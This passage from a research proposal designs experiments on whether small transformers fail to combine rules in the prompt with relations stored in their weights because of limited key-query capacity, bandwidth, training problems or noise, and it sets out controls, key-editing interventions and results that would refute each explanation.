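To solve each problem, the network must combine a rule in the prompt with a relation stored in its weights. Before training, a program invents 4,096 words and gives some of them a fixed partner, so that a "dax", for example, always counts as a "wug". A prompt might then contain the rule "if there is a wug, the alarm sounds" and the fact "there is a dax". To conclude that the alarm sounds, the network must recall that a dax is a wug, because that relation isn't in the prompt. Every problem also has a literal version, in which the fact is "there is a wug". This version requires the same rule but no stored relation, so a network that fails only on the first version is failing to recall the relation, not to apply modus ponens.

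The word vectors are random and stay fixed during training, as in Adler's experiments. Otherwise the network could give "dax" and "wug" similar vectors, which would make them easy to match. The MLPs are only 16 units wide, so that they can't store many relations.

The first stage tests whether the key-query limit exists, using a one-layer network and rules with one condition, each in a single position. Adler did something very similar in a one-layer transformer with GPT-2's word vectors, using pairs of words instead of rules. The second stage tests whether the limit still matters in more realistic networks, with four and eight layers. It uses Vompa and Tammet's Horn-clause problems, with up to three conditions per rule and six steps. Deeper networks can get around the limit because an early layer can turn "dax" into "wug" through its value matrices, so that later heads only have to match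 identical words.

| What changes | Values | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stored relations | 0, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 | Vocabulary; training examples per relation |
| Total key dimension (D_K) | 16 to 512 | Word vectors 256 wide; total width of the values |
| Number of heads | 1 to 32 | D_K |
| Layers | 1, 4, 8 | Design of each layer |
| Rules in the prompt | 8 to 64 | Number of steps to the answer |
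| Training data | Ordinary problems, or shortcut-free pairs | Number of problems |

The number of examples per relation has to stay the same because, in a training set of fixed size, four times as many relations would leave a quarter as many examples of each. Failures could then come from too little training on each relation.

Training also has to include the longest prompts. Vompa and Tammet trained networks on problems with up to 30 statements, then tested them on problems with up to 60. On label-priority problems, the accuracy of their best eight-layer network without MLPs fell from 85.7% to 80.9% with direct answers and from 97.4% to 88.2% with written steps. A bandwidth limit should have hurt the direct answers more, but the result is weak evidence about bandwidth because the network had never trained on problems of that size.

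One-layer networks take little enough compute that nearly every combination can be trained. Vompa and Tammet's eight-layer networks took about 12 hours each on one A100 graphics card. The second stage would combine two numbers of relations, three values of D_K, two kinds of data and two depths, for a total of 24 settings. With ten runs of each, it would take up to about 2,900 hours, or 120 days on one card.

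Each stored relation appears in 20 test problems with different conclusions, rule orders and irrelevant rules. Having 20 versions makes it easy to tell errors that recur on the same relations from independent errors. To check that the failures are stable, researchers can use ten of the versions to identify the failing relations and the other ten to retest them.

### What each explanation predicts

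| Explanation | When failures appear | Which cases fail | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage limit | Above a number of relations that rises with D_K | The same relations each time, especially those with overlapping keys | More key dimensions |
| Bandwidth limit | When more information has to cross the prompt, whatever the number of relations | Long or heavily linked problems, including literal twins | Written steps |
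| Training | At sizes where a working solution exists | Cases that a shortcut gets wrong or the data rarely cover | Better data or a better training task, at the same size |
| Noise | At any size | No particular relation; errors are independent across versions | A majority vote over versions |

The storage explanation also predicts how far the threshold should move. If it follows Adler's lower bound, going from 1,024 to 4,096 relations in a vocabulary of 4,096 words should multiply the necessary D_K by

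(4,096 × log₂ 4,096) / (1,024 × log₂ 16,384) = (4 × 12) / 14 ≈ 3.4

Doubling the width of the word vectors should halve it. A training problem could also get worse as relations are added, but there is no obvious reason it would match both ratios.

The prediction about overlapping keys can become circular. If a wrong word's key outscores the right one, the head selects the wrong word by definition, so finding such overlaps in failed cases doesn't test the prediction. Researchers should therefore create the overlaps themselves before training. They could choose a random tenth of the target words and give each a vector fairly close to another word's (a cosine of 0.6, where unrelated vectors have a cosine near 0). If storage is the limit, these words should fail first as D_K shrinks and recover as it grows.

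### Telling a shortage of room from a failure of training

Increasing D_K adds weights as well as capacity, and can make training easier or harder. In Vompa and Tammet's two-layer networks, doubling the width from 256 to 512 lowered accuracy on five-step, one-condition problems from 84% (±1) to 73% (±18). The extra width can't have reduced capacity, so at least one of the three wide runs probably trained badly. Changing the number of heads at a fixed D_K avoids part of this problem because the query and key matrices keep the same shape and number of weights. But it can still affect how easily the network trains, as Adler's failed single-head runs suggest.

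Averages over runs are also misleading here. Adler's thresholds are based on average scores, so a few failed runs can raise them. To test whether a network has enough capacity, researchers should use the best of the ten runs, because a single success shows that the size is sufficient. The average measures how reliably training finds a solution.

A sharp threshold wouldn't prove a storage limit either. In the cellular-automaton experiments from *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, accuracy on the withheld XOR pattern stayed near zero until accuracy on the other patterns passed about 85%, then rose steeply. If wider networks merely reach such a point sooner, stopping every run after the same number of steps would produce a threshold that looks like a capacity limit, so runs should continue well after accuracy levels off. In the same paper, the performance of a network of fixed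 size fell steeply when the share of withheld patterns rose from 44% to 50%, so gaps in the data can cause a threshold too.

The most decisive control is to build a solution by hand at a size where training fails. For the matching step, researchers can use Adler's construction with random signatures, described earlier. With 4,096 words and 256 dimensions, it needs 16 heads, each covering 256 source words. Multiplying the signature tables by the transposed matrix of word vectors gives weights that work on the compressed vectors.

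If the hand-built network solves the problems, capacity was sufficient and the fault lies in training. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because Adler's proof requires a minimum head width that depends on an unspecified constant, and training may find a more compact arrangement. Researchers could then train a layer of the same size on the relations alone, with no rules to apply. If the layer learned them, that would show it has enough capacity to store the relations.

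Researchers could build the rest of the network by adapting the BERT that Zhang and colleagues built by hand or by using the ALTA compiler (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024). ALTA gives every possible value of a categorical variable its own dimension, so a compiled matching step for 4,096 words would be far too wide, and researchers would have to replace it with Adler's compressed version.

ALTA also allows a test that falls between building the network by hand and training it the ordinary way. Researchers run the program on the training problems, record its variables after each step, and train the network to reproduce them. Shaw and colleagues found that this was sometimes enough for a transformer to learn an algorithm that it hadn't learned from answers alone. If this method works here at a size where ordinary training fails, the network had enough capacity for the rule.

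Pairs designed to be free of shortcuts also need checking. Vompa and Tammet's pairs only reduced the correlation between the answer and the number of rules that conclude the queried statement, from 0.49 to 0.13. They also warn that a network could learn to recognise the altered copies and keep using the old shortcuts on the originals. Training a separate classifier to tell copies from originals would show how serious this problem is. If the classifier does much better than chance, a remaining failure could still be due to a shortcut.

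### Separating overlapping keys in a trained network

Researchers can test directly whether interference causes a particular failure. In the earlier example, the query from "lorry" gave "vehicle" a score of 5.0 and "barrier" 5.3, so the wrong word got more attention. The intervention removes from the key for "barrier" whatever it shares with the key for "vehicle":

k_barrier(new) = k_barrier − c × k_vehicle, where c = (k_barrier · k_vehicle) / (k_vehicle · k_vehicle)

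If c is 0.6, the score for "barrier" falls to 5.3 − 0.6 × 5.0 = 2.3 and the share of attention on "vehicle" rises from 43% to 94%, so the missing case should return.

The same edit does little for a relation the network never learned. If the scores were 0.2 for "vehicle" and 2.0 for "barrier", the edit would raise the share for "vehicle" only from 14% to 16%. Researchers can check this on relations they deliberately left out of training, and compare both results with those of random edits of the same size.

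A recovered case shows that the keys interfered, but not that the layer lacked capacity, because training may have placed the keys badly. The next step is to change the key weights so that all the failing relations work at once, and then retest every relation. If they all work at the original key dimension D_K, the layer had enough capacity. If each repair breaks another relation, and adding key dimensions prevents this, limited capacity is the likely cause.

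Researchers should choose a simple form for the edit before running the test. Vompa and Tammet cite a result that, with a flexible enough non-linear mapping, researchers can match any neural network to any algorithm, even if the network can't do the task. Fixing a simple edit beforehand leaves them much less freedom to find a false match.

### Open-weight language models

Researchers can't retrain a large open-weight model at a dozen key widths, but they can apply parts of the design to it. They could start with relations the model has already learned, such as that a lorry is a vehicle, and compare problems that depend on those relations with the problems' literal twins. One-step problems are best for direct answers, since the 30-billion-parameter models in Vompa and Tammet's tests fell to chance at two steps on label-priority problems. If failures recur for the same pairs of words and disappear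 when a distracting word changes, researchers can try the key edit on those cases.

They could also increase the load by teaching the model thousands of invented relations while training only its query and key weights. If storage is short, the model should start to fail on some older relations, and a copy with extra key dimensions should fail on fewer. Fine-tuning often damages older knowledge for other reasons, so both copies need regular training on the old relations.

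Some models differ in key capacity by design. Adler notes that models such as Llama 3 share keys and values among groups of heads, which saves computation but can reduce quality. Researchers could increase the sharing in one model, retrain it briefly, and check whether it loses accuracy mainly on particular relations. This test would give weaker evidence than changing the keys alone, because the heads share values too.

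### Results that would refute the explanation

Several results would count against a storage limit as the cause of partial rules:

- A hand-built network, or one trained on better data, solves every case at the size where ordinary training fails.
- The point at which failures begin doesn't move with D_K or the number of stored relations.
- Words with deliberately overlapping vectors fail no more often than others.
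- Separating the keys restores no more cases than a random edit does.
- The threshold appears in one-layer networks but vanishes in deeper ones with the same D_K per layer. The limit would then be real but of little importance to language models, which have dozens of layers.

One published result already resembles a refutation of the capacity explanation. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to search graphs, with practically unlimited data. The networks learned to search when the training distribution was right, but had more difficulty as the graphs grew, and neither more parameters nor written steps solved this. If failures in the proposed experiment also grew with the number of rules, and neither D_K nor written steps affected them, storage and bandwidth would both be poor explanations. Their result doesn't settle the matter,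 because the graph task doesn't require storing many relations in the weights.

Another possible result is that the network solves the literal twins at every size but, above the predicted threshold, fails problems with stored relations. Adler's limit would then be real, but the network would still apply modus ponens whenever it recognised that a fact met a condition. It would lack only some of the relations it needs to recognise this.
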